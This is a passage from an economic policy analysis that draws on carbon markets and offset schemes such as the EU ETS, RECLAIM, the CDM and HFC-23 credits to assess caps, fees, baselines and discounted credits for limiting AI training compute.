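Colmer and colleagues used such differences to compare French manufacturers in the scheme with similar manufacturers outside it. Their records of fuel use began in 1996, and they found suitable matches for 149 of the 252 regulated firms. The two groups' emissions followed nearly the same path until trading began in 2005, when those of the regulated firms dropped. The regulated firms' emissions were 14 percent lower than expected from the comparison group in the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, and 16 percent lower in the second,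 from 2008 to 2012. Colmer and colleagues calculate that the scheme accounted for 28 to 47 percent of the total fall in industrial emissions over those years.

Even after matching, a typical regulated firm emitted about two and a half times as much as a typical unregulated one, compared with about 43 times as much before matching. The largest polluters often had no counterpart and dropped out of the comparison. Colmer and colleagues also cite mixed results from other countries, with one study finding reductions in Norway and others finding none in Germany or Lithuania.

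The 16 percent estimate also covers only French manufacturers, so it doesn't measure how much the whole scheme reduced emissions. A French firm that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances to a power station in another country. As long as the cap was binding, the power station could then emit as much as the French firm had cut.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes, including carbon taxes. On average, the schemes reduced emissions by 10.4 percent compared with what would have happened without them. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish clear effects than null results, and correcting for this lowered the average to 6.8 percent. The estimate for the EU scheme was 7.3 percent before the correction.

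If the scheme also cut emissions by 7.3 percent in 2023, when they were 47.6 percent below their 2005 level, emissions would have been about 43 percent below that level without it. The effect was probably larger than 7.3 percent by 2023, because most of the evidence comes from years when the carbon price averaged about $20, and the review cites studies in which the effect grew as the scheme became stricter. *The European Union Emissions Trading System might yield large co-benefits* (Basaglia, Grunau and Drupp, 2024) is a newer comparison of regulated and unregulated sectors, but it doesn't update the carbon estimate because it covers sulphur dioxide, fine particulates and nitrogen oxides.

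Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged that 46 percent of the studies behind these averages had a medium or high risk of bias, and only about 30 percent of the estimates came from samples large enough to detect an effect reliably. The largest reduction they report, 21 percent, is for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States. Emissions fell much faster in the member states than elsewhere, but the carbon price should not get all the credit, because allowances cost only about $3 a tonne on average and the market started at around the same time as the shale gas boom, which made gas much cheaper.

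A 20 percent reduction is a good result for an emissions market, but the same cut in training compute wouldn't delay AI development by much. If developers would otherwise double their training compute every six months, a 20 percent cut would put them about two months behind, and a 7.3 percent cut about three weeks. Regulators could set a compute cap much stricter than any of these emissions caps, but they would have little experience to draw on.

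The way firms cut their emissions is also a poor precedent for compute. The French manufacturers invested in cleaner production, and Colmer and colleagues found no sign that they produced less or employed fewer people. This is an excellent outcome for a carbon market, since the aim is to make the same cement and glass with less carbon. An AI developer could do the equivalent by finding a better algorithm and training an equally capable model with fewer operations. It would comply with the cap and total compute would fall, but the model would be just as dangerous.

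### Caps that limit nothing

A cap reduces use only if it is lower than use would otherwise have been, which the regulator has to estimate in advance.

The EU set its first-phase cap higher than emissions. Allowances initially cost more than €30, but the price halved in April 2006 when evidence of the surplus emerged, and by the end of 2007 they were almost worthless. Colmer and colleagues nevertheless estimate that French manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 percent in this phase. A likely reason is that firms invested while the price was high or because they expected a stricter second phase. Futures contracts for second-phase allowances still cost €15 to €20 in 2006 and 2007.

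Regulators in Los Angeles and Surat also began with too many allowances. RECLAIM's cap didn't bind until 1999, five years after the programme started, and many observers believe industry would not have accepted the programme otherwise. In Surat, the regulator based its first cap of 280 tons a month on the assumption that every plant ran at full capacity and emitted the highest permitted concentration. Once the instruments gave better data, it lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons a month.

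In each case the regulator set the cap before it had good measurements. Most European countries hadn't collected data on firms' carbon emissions until the scheme required it. A compute regulator could reduce the risk of doing the same by requiring a year or so of disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose before it issued any allowances. But it shouldn't base each developer's free allocation on that year's use, because that would give developers a reason to use as much compute as possible.

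Christoph acknowledges that the EU issued too many allowances at first, but points out that regulators later tightened the cap. Regulators may have less time to correct a cap on compute. The EU's first phase lasted three years. If training compute doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold in that time.

An allowance price close to zero is the quickest warning that a cap is too loose, because it means traders don't expect the cap to limit anyone. A high price is weaker evidence that the cap will limit emissions, because traders may be wrong about future demand. It also doesn't show how large the reduction is. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found no clear relationship between a scheme's carbon price and the size of its effect. China's regional pilot markets reduced emissions by an estimated 13.1 percent at prices below $8, probably in part because cutting emissions was cheaper there.

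### Saving allowances for later

Banking lets unused allowances from one period weaken the cap in a later one. Suppose a cap allows 100 units a year, and use without a scheme would be 80 units in each of the first two years, then 110, 120 and 130. If allowances expire at the end of each year, the cap has no effect for two years and then reduces use by 10, 20 and 30 units, or 60 in total. If firms can bank allowances, they save 40 in the first two years and use them later, so the cap reduces use by only 20 units over the five years.

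From 2008, the EU let firms carry allowances from one phase into the next, just as the recession reduced the number they needed. A large surplus built up, and the price briefly returned to €30 before falling to between €8 and €15 for the rest of the second phase. The EU later created a reserve to take surplus allowances off the market.

A ban on banking also has drawbacks. In RECLAIM, allowances were valid for only twelve months, so the early surplus affected only the early years. But when California's electricity crisis forced power stations to run much harder, firms had no saved allowances to use. The price of the right to emit a ton of nitrogen oxides rose from about $2,000 in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. Banking also gives firms a reason to cut emissions early, when cuts are cheap, and save the allowances for years when they expect a higher price.

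The case against banking allowances is stronger for compute than for carbon, because a developer could save allowances for several years and then use them all in one enormous training run. As algorithms improved, the developer could also train a more capable model with the saved allowances than it could have when they were issued. Allowances that expire after a few months would prevent both and make it easier to correct a cap. The regulator in Surat could lower its cap within a few months partly because no plant had any old allowances left.

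### Price floors as insurance

If a cap turns out to be too high, a minimum price for certificates can still give firms a reason to cut emissions. In the example of factories A and B, 200 certificates had no effect because the factories emitted only 200 tonnes. Suppose the regulator instead auctions the certificates and accepts no bid below $30. A can cut a tonne for only $20, so it cuts as many tonnes as it can at that cost and buys fewer certificates. The regulator keeps the unsold certificates, and total emissions fall below the cap.

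RGGI uses this kind of floor. The states sell most of their allowances at auction and won't sell below a reserve price. Their first cap was well above actual emissions, and several early auctions sold only some of their allowances, at the reserve price. The floor kept the price from collapsing as it did in the EU's first phase, but it was so low that power stations had only a weak incentive to cut emissions.

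A reserve price works only if firms need to buy at auction. If the regulator gives away more allowances than firms need, firms can trade the surplus among themselves at any price. Surat's regulator therefore set a stronger floor by promising to buy back unused allowances at 5 rupees per kilogram. Market prices ranged from this floor to 16 rupees. Buying back a large surplus could be expensive, so a compute regulator that gave away most of its allowances would need a budget for it.

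The effect of a price floor on training compute is uncertain. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a floor of 50 cents per chip-hour would raise the cost of computing by 25 percent. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite analyses in which a 1 percent rise in the price of fuel reduces its use by 0.31 to 0.85 percent in the long run. If developers responded in the same way, the floor would reduce training compute by about 7 to 17 percent. But developers who believe they are racing for an enormous prize may respond much less than drivers and factories do.

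Surat also had a price ceiling of 100 rupees, at which the regulator promised to sell as many allowances as plants wanted. Prices never came close to it during the trial. A ceiling protects firms from a price spike, but if prices reach it, the cap no longer limits total use.

### Forecasting the compute that a cap should limit

Emissions are easier to forecast than compute. According to the Umweltbundesamt, emissions from power stations and industrial plants in the EU scheme fell by about 2 percent in 2025 and 6.5 percent in 2024. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by only a few percent each year, yet regulators have still issued too many allowances.

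Small errors about the growth of compute add up much faster. Suppose a regulator announces that in two years' time developers may use eight times as much training compute as they use today. The effect depends on how quickly use would have grown without the cap:

| Time for use to double without a cap | Use after two years without a cap | Effect of a cap at eight times today's use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64 times today's | Reduces use by 87.5 percent |
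| 6 months | 16 times today's | Reduces use by half |
| 8 months | 8 times today's | None |
| 12 months | 4 times today's | None, and half the allowances are left over |

A regulator might expect use to double every six months and set a cap for two years ahead at half the expected level. If use doubled every eight months instead, the cap would achieve nothing. If it doubled every four months, the cap would be four times as strict as intended, and developers would press the regulator to issue more allowances and might well succeed.

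Shorter periods reduce the problem. If the regulator set the cap three months ahead instead of two years, it would forecast about 1.7 times today's use if use doubled every four months, and 1.3 times if it doubled every eight. But the regulator would have to decide in advance how to revise the cap. Otherwise, developers could increase their use in one period to obtain more allowances in the next.

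### When a fee would do better

A regulator could charge a fee per unit of compute and let developers decide how much to use, instead of fixing the amount and letting the market set the price. If the regulator knew exactly how much each reduction would cost developers, either method could achieve the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method is better when the regulator doesn't know those costs.

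Suppose a regulator expects the ideal reduction to be 20 units of compute, the point at which cutting one more unit would cost developers $50 and prevent $50 of harm. Each further unit costs $2 more to cut than the last, but the true cost of every unit is equally likely to be $20 higher or $20 lower than the regulator expects. A cap requires a cut of 20 units in both cases. With a fee of $50 per unit, developers cut 10 units if costs are higher than expected and 30 if they are lower.

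Whether the fee or the cap is the bigger mistake depends on how quickly the harm from another unit rises as total use grows. If it rises by 50 cents with each unit, the ideal cut is 12 units when costs are high and 28 when they are low, so the fee misses the ideal by 2 units and the cap by 8. If it rises by $8 with each unit, the ideal cut is 18 units when costs are high and 22 when they are low, so the cap misses by 2 and the fee by 8.

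| How quickly the harm from another unit rises | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per unit | $80 | $5 |
| $8 per unit | $20 | $320 |

The expected advantage of a fee over a cap is σ²(c − b)/(2c²), where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, c is how much more each successive unit costs to cut, and b is how much the harm from another unit rises with total use. A fee is better if c > b, and a cap is better if c < b. More uncertainty about costs increases the advantage of whichever method is better, but doesn't change which one it is.

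Many economists have used this result to argue for a carbon tax. Warming depends on the carbon dioxide accumulated over many decades, so one more tonne does about the same harm whether this year's emissions are slightly high or low. If the harm from compute also grew steadily, say because each additional model made fraud a little easier, a fee would probably be better than a cap.

A cap would be better than a fee if there were a dangerous threshold, such as an amount of research compute beyond which AI systems could rapidly improve their successors, and the regulator knew roughly where it was. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 1,000 units with equal probability, each additional unit in that range would add the same amount to the chance of crossing it. Expected harm would then grow steadily, as it does without a threshold, and Weitzman's formula would again favour a fee.

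The basic formula leaves out another argument for a cap. Weitzman's simplest case assumes that errors in estimating the cost of cutting are unrelated to errors in estimating the harm. With AI they may well be related, because a breakthrough that makes training compute more valuable to developers could also make it more dangerous. With a fee, developers would use more compute after such a breakthrough, just when the regulator would want them to use less. A cap would hold the total constant and let the certificate price rise.

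The regulator would have to tolerate that higher price. When the price of RECLAIM allowances rose sharply in 2001, the regulator in Los Angeles took fourteen power producers out of the market and ordered them to install better pollution controls. It also charged them $15,000 for each ton they emitted above their allocation, which in effect replaced their cap with a fee. The producers didn't return to the market until 2007.

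## Issuing credits for restraint: baselines and additionality

A cap or a fee makes developers pay for the compute they use. A regulator could instead reward developers for compute they don't use, by giving them credits they can sell to developers under a cap. Participation is voluntary, so this is tempting where the regulator can't impose a cap, for example on developers in another country.

The number of credits is the seller's baseline minus its actual use. A regulator can measure actual use, but the baseline is a guess about what the seller would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer plans to use 60 units of training compute next year but tells the regulator it plans to use 100, and the regulator accepts 100 as its baseline. The developer uses 60 units and receives 40 credits. It sells them to a second developer with a cap of 100 units, which then uses 140. Together they use 200 units,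 40 more than the 160 they would have used without the credits.

The excess remains even if the seller makes some real cuts, as factory A did. A seller with baseline B, true plan P and actual use U receives B − U credits for cutting its use by P − U. If buyers use all the credits, total use changes by (B − U) − (P − U) = B − P. Total use therefore rises by one unit for each unit by which the baseline exceeds the true plan, and falls only if the baseline is below the true plan.

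### Would it have happened anyway?

A reduction is *additional* if it would not have happened without the payment for it. The largest attempt to sort additional reductions from the rest was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Projects in developing countries, which had no emissions limits, earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided emitting. Industrialised countries and their firms bought the credits and counted them towards their own limits.

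Applicants had to convince the national government, an independent auditor and the CDM's Executive Board that their project was additional. For renewable energy, the usual test was the expected rate of return. If the benchmark was 10 percent, a wind farm passed if it would return 9 percent without credits and 11 percent with them. So the owner of a farm that would return 11 percent without credits had a reason to forecast 9. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) write in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* that applicants often left out the data behind their calculations and that the authorities could not verify the results.

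Calel and his co-authors examined 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. They looked for registered farms that were plainly better investments than a farm built without credits in the same state and year. The registered farm had to be larger, in a windier place and closer to a grid connection, so they didn't need to estimate how profitable each farm was. A 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat, for example, received credits. Another company built a 7.5-megawatt farm without them in the same year, ten miles away at Surajbari, although the site had less wind and was three miles farther from a substation. If the small farm was worth building without credits, the large one almost certainly was too.

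By this test, 257 of the 476 registered farms would very likely have been built without credits. They accounted for 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. The true share is probably higher, because a farm can be profitable without credits and still not beat a neighbour on all three measures. If firms under a cap used all these credits, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes.

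The farms without credits may have had some hidden advantage, such as a cheap loan, but the result held when Calel and colleagues compared only farms in the same village, or with turbines from the same manufacturer. The other registered farms may have reduced emissions by more than their credits covered, but to make up for the 257, they would have had to avoid 2.12 tonnes per credit.

A lottery would have given fewer credits to these farms than the screening did. This is partly because the Indian authorities wanted the projects that contributed most to development, so they tended to favour big farms on good sites, which needed the money least.

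The test also gives a yes-or-no answer. Newlin and Moffa (2025), in *Partial Additionality*, object that a wind farm may earn nearly all its money from electricity and still receive credits for every tonne of emissions it avoids. They would give such projects fewer credits. A small payment can determine whether a project goes ahead, and then the whole reduction is additional. But the smaller the payment is relative to the project's other income, the less likely it is to have changed the decision.

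Credits for restraint in compute use have a serious problem, which is that they can reward developers for cancelling training runs they would have cancelled anyway. Suppose a developer expects a run to cost $500 million and bring in $2 billion. It would go ahead even if it could earn $100 million in credits by cancelling. But a developer that had already dropped a similar run because its chips arrived late would gladly claim the $100 million.

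### When the seller's country also has a cap

The Kyoto Protocol's other crediting scheme, Joint Implementation, had a safeguard that the CDM lacked. The selling country had its own emissions limit and had to cancel one of its allowances for each credit it issued. In principle, if a credit was false, the country had to make up the difference with a real cut.

The safeguard failed because several countries had far more allowances than they needed and could cancel the spare ones at no cost. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, found that about 95 percent of the scheme's 872 million credits came from countries with a large surplus. They read the documents for a random sample of 60 projects and judged the additionality claims implausible for 73 percent of the credits and questionable for another 12 percent. They estimated that the scheme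 may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

Kollmuss and her co-authors acknowledge that these are subjective judgements based on limited public information, but some of the evidence is strong. Thirty gas-network projects in Ukraine started between 2003 and 2006, but most did not receive official endorsement as credit projects until 2012. Their owners can hardly have been counting on the credits when they decided to build. Other Ukrainian projects earned credits for digging coal out of waste heaps that might otherwise have caught fire. Their claims implied that they accounted for around 30 percent of Ukraine's coal production.

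Independent auditors had approved these claims, but the project owners chose and paid the auditors, and almost all the credits came from a track in which nobody penalised an auditor for poor work. In the sample, 77 percent of the projects that the busiest auditor had approved had implausible claims, compared with 12 percent for all the other auditors. Either that firm was more lenient or owners with weak cases sought it out. A compute regulator could avoid the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

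### How many credits were real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. For each type of project, they divided the emission reductions that researchers could find by the number of credits issued. About 812 million of the 972 million credits, or roughly five in six, probably represented no real reduction.

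| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | None found | Farms with credits looked no less profitable than farms without them |
| Forest management in the United States | None found | Owners were already logging less than the baseline assumed |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11 percent | Projects overestimated how much people used the stoves and how much fuel they saved |
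| Destruction of SF₆, an industrial gas | 16 percent | Plants produced more of the gas |
| Avoided deforestation | 25 percent | Baselines assumed too much deforestation |
| Destruction of HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68 percent | Plants produced more of the gas |

"None found" means that the studies detected no statistically significant reduction. Probst and colleagues count this as zero, though there may have been a small reduction. The 972 million credits are only 19 percent of those issued worldwide, and several common types of project had no studies good enough to include. On the other hand, the estimate does not account for some ways in which credits fail, such as a protected forest later burning down.

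The cookstove result is based partly on a randomised trial in India. Researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. Forty percent of the households with a new stove kept using the old one, and some may have cooked larger meals.

Researchers agree much less about individual projects than about the average. Two teams independently assessed the same 26 forest projects. One concluded that 10.5 percent of the credits were real and the other 18.5 percent, but their estimates for particular projects were only moderately correlated. A regulator could conclude from this that forest credits as a class were worth little, but could not reliably correct each project's baseline.

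### Why the wrong sellers volunteer

The Californian forest credits went wrong even though the baseline came from public data and owners had little opportunity to lie. The baseline was often the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. Owners whose forests already held more than the average could earn credits without changing anything, while owners with less had no reason to join.

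Probst and colleagues describe a study of 90 of these projects in which the enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades before the scheme. Logging fell on land belonging to investment firms but rose on other owners' land, and the two roughly cancelled out. A second study found no extra carbon in 16 projects in California itself. Badgley and colleagues examined 72 projects and found systematic over-crediting caused by who had chosen to join.

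The same would happen with compute even if the average baseline were exactly right. Suppose a regulator gives two developers a baseline of 60 units each. One would have used 40 units and the other 80. The first joins, changes nothing and sells 20 credits. The second would have to cut 20 units before it earned any credits, so it stays out. Total use rises by the 20 units that the first developer's credits allow their buyers to use.

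However, Liu and Martin (2016) studied Indian manufacturers involved in more than 600 CDM projects and found no evidence that applicants were more likely than similar firms to have falling emissions before they applied.

Chinese manufacturers who joined the CDM had the opposite problem, because they were growing quickly. They forecast that their emissions would fall by 20 percent, but Chen, Ryan and Xu (2025), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, found that emissions rose by 49 percent over four years compared with similar firms that hadn't applied. They attribute 35 percentage points of the rise to fast-growing firms being more likely to join, and the other 14 to the projects, which made the firms more efficient and so helped them expand. According to VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), emissions per unit of output stayed flat.

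These firms are probably the closest precedent for AI developers. The CDM paid them for new equipment, such as systems that recover waste heat, but didn't limit their total emissions. A compute scheme that gave credits for each cancelled run or more efficient training method would have the same flaw, because a developer could collect the credits and use more compute elsewhere. The regulator would have to base credits on a developer's total training compute.

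### Paid to destroy a waste gas

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kyoto rules treated a tonne of it as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant could cheaply earn thousands of credits by burning one tonne. *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimated that the profit from the credits was up to five times the profit from the refrigerant.

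The destruction was usually additional, since plants had no commercial reason to pay for it. But the number of credits depended on how much HFC-23 a plant produced, which its managers could influence. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant typically produces 15 to 40 tonnes of HFC-23, depending on how it runs the process. If a plant increased its HFC-23 from 15 tonnes to 30 and received credit for destroying all of it, its credits would double from 175,500 to 351,000, although the extra gas existed only because of the scheme.

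The CDM's rules to prevent this were too weak. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a panel of UN experts confirmed that the crediting method had major loopholes, and the CDM's Executive Board suspended it in 2010. The board later revised the method, and the EU banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market.

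Two Russian projects under Joint Implementation provided something close to an experiment. They at first followed the CDM's safeguards. In mid-2011, while the scandal over the CDM plants was in the news, they dropped the safeguards and applied the change retroactively from January 2010. Their production of waste gas immediately jumped to levels they had never reached before, and the timing makes it unlikely that anything other than dropping the safeguards caused the jump. Kollmuss and colleagues report that these projects and a third that never had safeguards received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued without safeguards.

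Even so, HFC-23 credits have the best record of the six types in Probst and colleagues' synthesis. Plants exaggerated the amount of gas, but much of what they destroyed would otherwise have gone into the air. Regulators could also identify the problem and exclude these credits. Excluding only the Indian wind farms that hadn't needed credits would have been much harder.

### Whether reforms have helped

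Some reforms exclude the worst types of project. Verra and the Gold Standard, two organisations that certify credits, have stopped accepting wind farms in most countries, though the newer Global Carbon Council still accepts them. Other reforms add checks. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, founded in 2021, assesses whether each organisation's method for a type of project meets a common standard. The Offset Guide (2024), a handbook for buyers, warns that bad projects can still pass under a good method. Private firms rate individual projects, but their scores for the same project sometimes differ widely.

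The best evidence that stricter rules work comes from comparing methods. Of the cookstove methods that researchers examined, a Gold Standard method that measures fuel use directly, instead of asking households about it, had the lowest risk of over-crediting. Nitric acid plants, which emit the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide, did even better. In most of Western Europe, their baselines were strict benchmarks of 1.4 to 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. Of the six largest types of Joint Implementation project, Kollmuss and colleagues rated only this one highly. A newer CDM method for nitric acid plants probably awards them fewer credits than their reductions justify.

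It is much less clear whether credits as a whole have improved. The Integrity Council was still assessing methods in 2024, so Probst and colleagues could not test its effect. Old credits also remain in circulation. At the 2021 Glasgow climate conference, governments agreed to allow an estimated 3 billion tonnes' worth of CDM credits into the CDM's replacement. According to VoxDev, the Paris Agreement and the new Chinese and Indian markets all allow trade in credits under rules similar to the CDM's.

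### Four baselines for compute

A regulator could measure training compute about as well as the gas from a nitric acid plant. But the baseline is harder to set for compute, because a developer's plans can change completely from year to year, while the chemistry of acid production changes little. Suppose a developer used 10 units last year. This year it would use about 28 units if its use doubled every eight months, or 80 if it doubled every four. Either forecast could be made honestly. But if the regulator set the baseline at 80 when the developer would have used 28 anyway, the developer would receive 52 credits without cutting its use, more than five times its total use last year.

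The simplest baseline is *past use*. Audited records would be hard to falsify, but developers could inflate their real use, as the refrigerant plants did. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and a credit for one chip-hour sells for 50 cents, a pointless hour-long run pays off if it raises the baseline for more than four years. It pays off sooner on idle chips, because the developer pays for little more than electricity. The regulator could prevent this by using records from before it announced the scheme.

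Growth is harder to deal with when the baseline is a developer's past use. A developer that used 25 units last year and would use 100 this year must cut its plans by three-quarters before it earns any credits. Most sellers would be developers whose use was falling anyway, and a new company would have a baseline of zero.

*Declared plans* allow for growth but are the easiest to inflate, as in the example of the developer that planned 60 units and declared 100. The regulator could ask for evidence such as chip orders and power contracts, but a developer could still buy chips to serve customers and claim it had meant them for training. This baseline favours anyone who writes a persuasive application, and it favours large developers because their plans to double their computing are believable.

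With an *industry benchmark*, the regulator might assume that a typical company uses 40 percent of its compute for training. A company with 1,000 units would then have a baseline of 400. If it mainly serves customers and has only ever used 200 units for training, it receives 200 credits a year without changing anything. If it buys another 500 units to serve more customers, its baseline rises by 200. Benchmarks worked for nitric acid because the amount of waste gas depends closely on the amount of acid produced, but a company's training doesn't depend on its other computing in the same way.

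Finally, the regulator could forecast use itself and set *a baseline below expected use*. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark of this kind for HFC-23. If the regulator expects a developer to use 60 units and sets the baseline at 45, a developer that cuts its use to 30 receives 15 credits for a real reduction of 30. Total use still falls by 15 after the buyer uses the credits.

The drawback is that the developer earns no credits for the first 15 units it gives up, so many developers won't take part. In *Net Mitigation through the CDM*, a report for the Swedish Energy Agency, Vrolijk and Phillips (2013) expected very conservative standard baselines to have little effect for this reason. Even with a low baseline, some false reductions still earn credits. A developer that had always planned to use only 35 units would receive 10 credits.

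| Baseline | How easily a developer could game it | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Past use | Fairly easily if later use counts, hardly at all if the records predate the scheme | Established developers, especially shrinking ones |
| Declared plans | Very easily | Large developers with believable plans for growth |
| Industry benchmark | Fairly easily, by adding other computing | Companies that do little training |
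| A standard below expected use | With difficulty, mainly by lobbying the regulator | Developers that were going to use much less than expected |

The last of these is the safest for limiting total use, but the margin has to be larger than the likely error in the forecast. For the developer that used 10 units last year, a baseline below 28 would be safe whether its use doubled every four months or every eight. But if it was on course for 80, it would have to give up more than 52 units before it earned any credits, and would almost certainly refuse.

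None of the four baselines prevents a developer from selling a delay as a reduction. The developer could postpone a 40-unit run from December to January, collect 40 credits for the first year and then do the run anyway. The buyer would already have used the credits. Forest schemes face the same problem when a credited forest burns down, so they hold back some credits as insurance.

A compute regulator could instead require sellers to buy credits whenever they later exceeded their baselines. The developer that postponed its run would have to buy credits for it in January. If the rule applied to every developer from the start, it would also solve the problem of the two developers with baselines of 60 units, because the one that wanted to use 80 would have to buy the other's 20 credits. But the scheme would then in effect be a fixed cap, which the regulator would need the power to impose. A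 regulator without that power could still make each credit cover less than one unit of the buyer's compute.

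## Discounting credits: how large a discount gives a net reduction

With a *discount*, each credit covers less than one unit of the buyer's use. If the discount is 20 percent, a credit covers 0.8 units, and a developer that exceeds its cap by 100 units must hand in 125 credits. In general, a discount d requires 1/(1 − d) credits for each unit, which is called the *surrender ratio*. The regulator can get the same result by issuing only 80 credits for every 100 units that a seller claims to have cut.

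Suppose the regulator issues N credits at a discount d, and a share q of them represents real cuts. Buyers can use (1 − d)N more units than their caps allow, while sellers use qN fewer units than they otherwise would. Total use changes by (1 − d)N − qN = N(1 − d − q), which is a reduction only if d > 1 − q. For example, if 60 percent of credits represent real cuts, the discount has to be more than 40 percent.

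The formula assumes that the buyers' caps are binding. Developers with more allowances than they need have no use for credits at any discount, so sellers would have no reason to cut their compute use.

If every credit is real, even a small discount produces a net reduction. Lazarus, Erickson and Schneider (2013), in *Potential for International Offsets to Provide a Net Decrease of GHG Emissions*, calculate that with a 20 percent discount, real cuts would exceed the emissions they offset by 25 percent, since 1/(1 − 0.2) − 1 = 0.25. Past carbon credits would have needed much larger discounts. If only about one in six was real, as Probst and colleagues estimate, a net reduction would have required buyers to hand in more than six credits for each tonne they emitted. No discount produces a net reduction from a type of project that makes no real cuts, because even a credit that covers only a tenth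 of a tonne adds that amount to total emissions.

The regulator also has to know q, and estimates vary widely. Lazarus and colleagues report a pessimistic estimate of 0.38 tonnes of real cuts for each CDM credit up to 2020 and an optimistic one of 1.55. On the first estimate the discount would have to exceed 62 percent, and on the second the CDM would need no discount. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Discounting offsets* calls discounting "no silver bullet" and lists the choice of rate as a difficulty for every version of it.

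### Why the simple rule understates the discount

The rule d > 1 − q treats the share of real credits as fixed, but a discount changes who sells. Lazarus and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $1,000 and earns 100 credits, so it must sell each credit for $10 to cover its cost. With a 20 percent discount, it earns only 80 credits and must sell each for $12.50. A project that would have gone ahead anyway has no minimum price, so a discount discourages the real cuts first.

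A discount can greatly reduce the supply of real credits without removing any false ones. Suppose developers could offer 100 credits for training compute. Forty are false because they are for runs the developers had already dropped, so they cost nothing to supply. The other 60 are real, and their costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10 per unit of compute given up. Buyers will pay $10 for the right to use one unit, so a credit discounted by a fraction d sells for 10(1 − d) dollars. At that price, developers supply only 60(1 − d) of the real credits but still supply all 40 false ones.

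Buyers' extra use is (1 − d)[40 + 60(1 − d)], and the real cuts are 60(1 − d). The change in total use is the first minus the second, (1 − d)(40 − 60d).

| Discount | Credits owed per unit | Real credits sold | False credits sold | Buyers' extra use | Change in total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 | +40 |
| 40 percent | 1.67 | 36 | 40 | 45.6 | +9.6 |
| 67 percent | 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
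| 83 percent | 6 | 10 | 40 | 8.3 | −1.7 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 6 | 40 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

The discount must be 67 percent to break even, but a regulator that measured q at 60 percent before introducing it would think 40 percent was enough. At 40 percent, credits would sell for $6, developers would no longer make 24 of the 60 real cuts, and total use would still rise by 9.6 units. If the regulator measured again, it would find that only 47 percent of the credits were real and might raise the discount to 53 percent, which would lead developers to drop more real cuts. Even the best possible discount, 83 percent, reduces total use by less than 2 units.

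The same calculation works for other values of q, the share of credits that are real without a discount, as long as costs are spread evenly up to the price. The break-even discount is (1 − q)/q and the best discount is 1/(2q).

| Share of credits that are real without a discount | Discount by the simple rule | True break-even discount | Best discount | Largest fall in total use per 100 potential credits |
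|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 50 percent | 25 units |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 11 percent | 56 percent | 17.8 units |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 25 percent | 63 percent | 11.3 units |
| 60 percent | 40 percent | 67 percent | 83 percent | 1.7 units |
| 50 percent or less | 50 percent or more | None | None | None |

In this model, no discount reduces total use if at least half of the credits are initially false. The simple rule is nearly right when almost all credits are real, so a discount works best when there are few false credits to offset. Better screening helps much more, because if the regulator could raise the real share from 60 to 80 percent by rejecting doubtful claims, the largest possible reduction would be more than six times as great.

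### When a large discount can work

A large discount eliminates fewer real cuts if those cuts are cheap. If the 60 real cuts in the example each cost less than $1, developers would still make them with an 80 percent discount, when credits sell for $2. Buyers would use 20 more units, but total use would fall by 40. If the real cuts each cost more than $6, a 40 percent discount would eliminate all of them, and the 40 false credits would still raise total use by 24 units.

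Industrial gas projects are the best example of cheap emission cuts. Lazarus and colleagues put the cost of destroying HFC-23 at about 50 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, including paperwork. At a credit price of $5, the CDM could therefore have applied a 90 percent discount without making the projects unprofitable. Their estimate for cutting nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants was about $5.20 a tonne, so those projects would have lost money at a credit price of $5 even without a discount. At $20, they would have broken even with a 74 percent discount.

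The CDM in effect introduced a large discount for HFC-23, because its revised method gave plants only about 30 credits for every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent they destroyed. Lazarus and colleagues forecast that in 2020 the plants would destroy the equivalent of 98 million tonnes and receive 27 million credits. At $5 per credit, a plant would still have earned about $1.50 for each tonne, three times the cost of destroying it. But the EU and Australia had banned most industrial gas credits issued after 2012, which removed much of the demand.

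Destroying HFC-23 was cheap and usually additional, and compute has no obvious equivalent. The training runs that cost a developer least to cancel are the least valuable ones, which it might well have cancelled without being paid, so a low cost is a reason to doubt that a cut in compute is additional.

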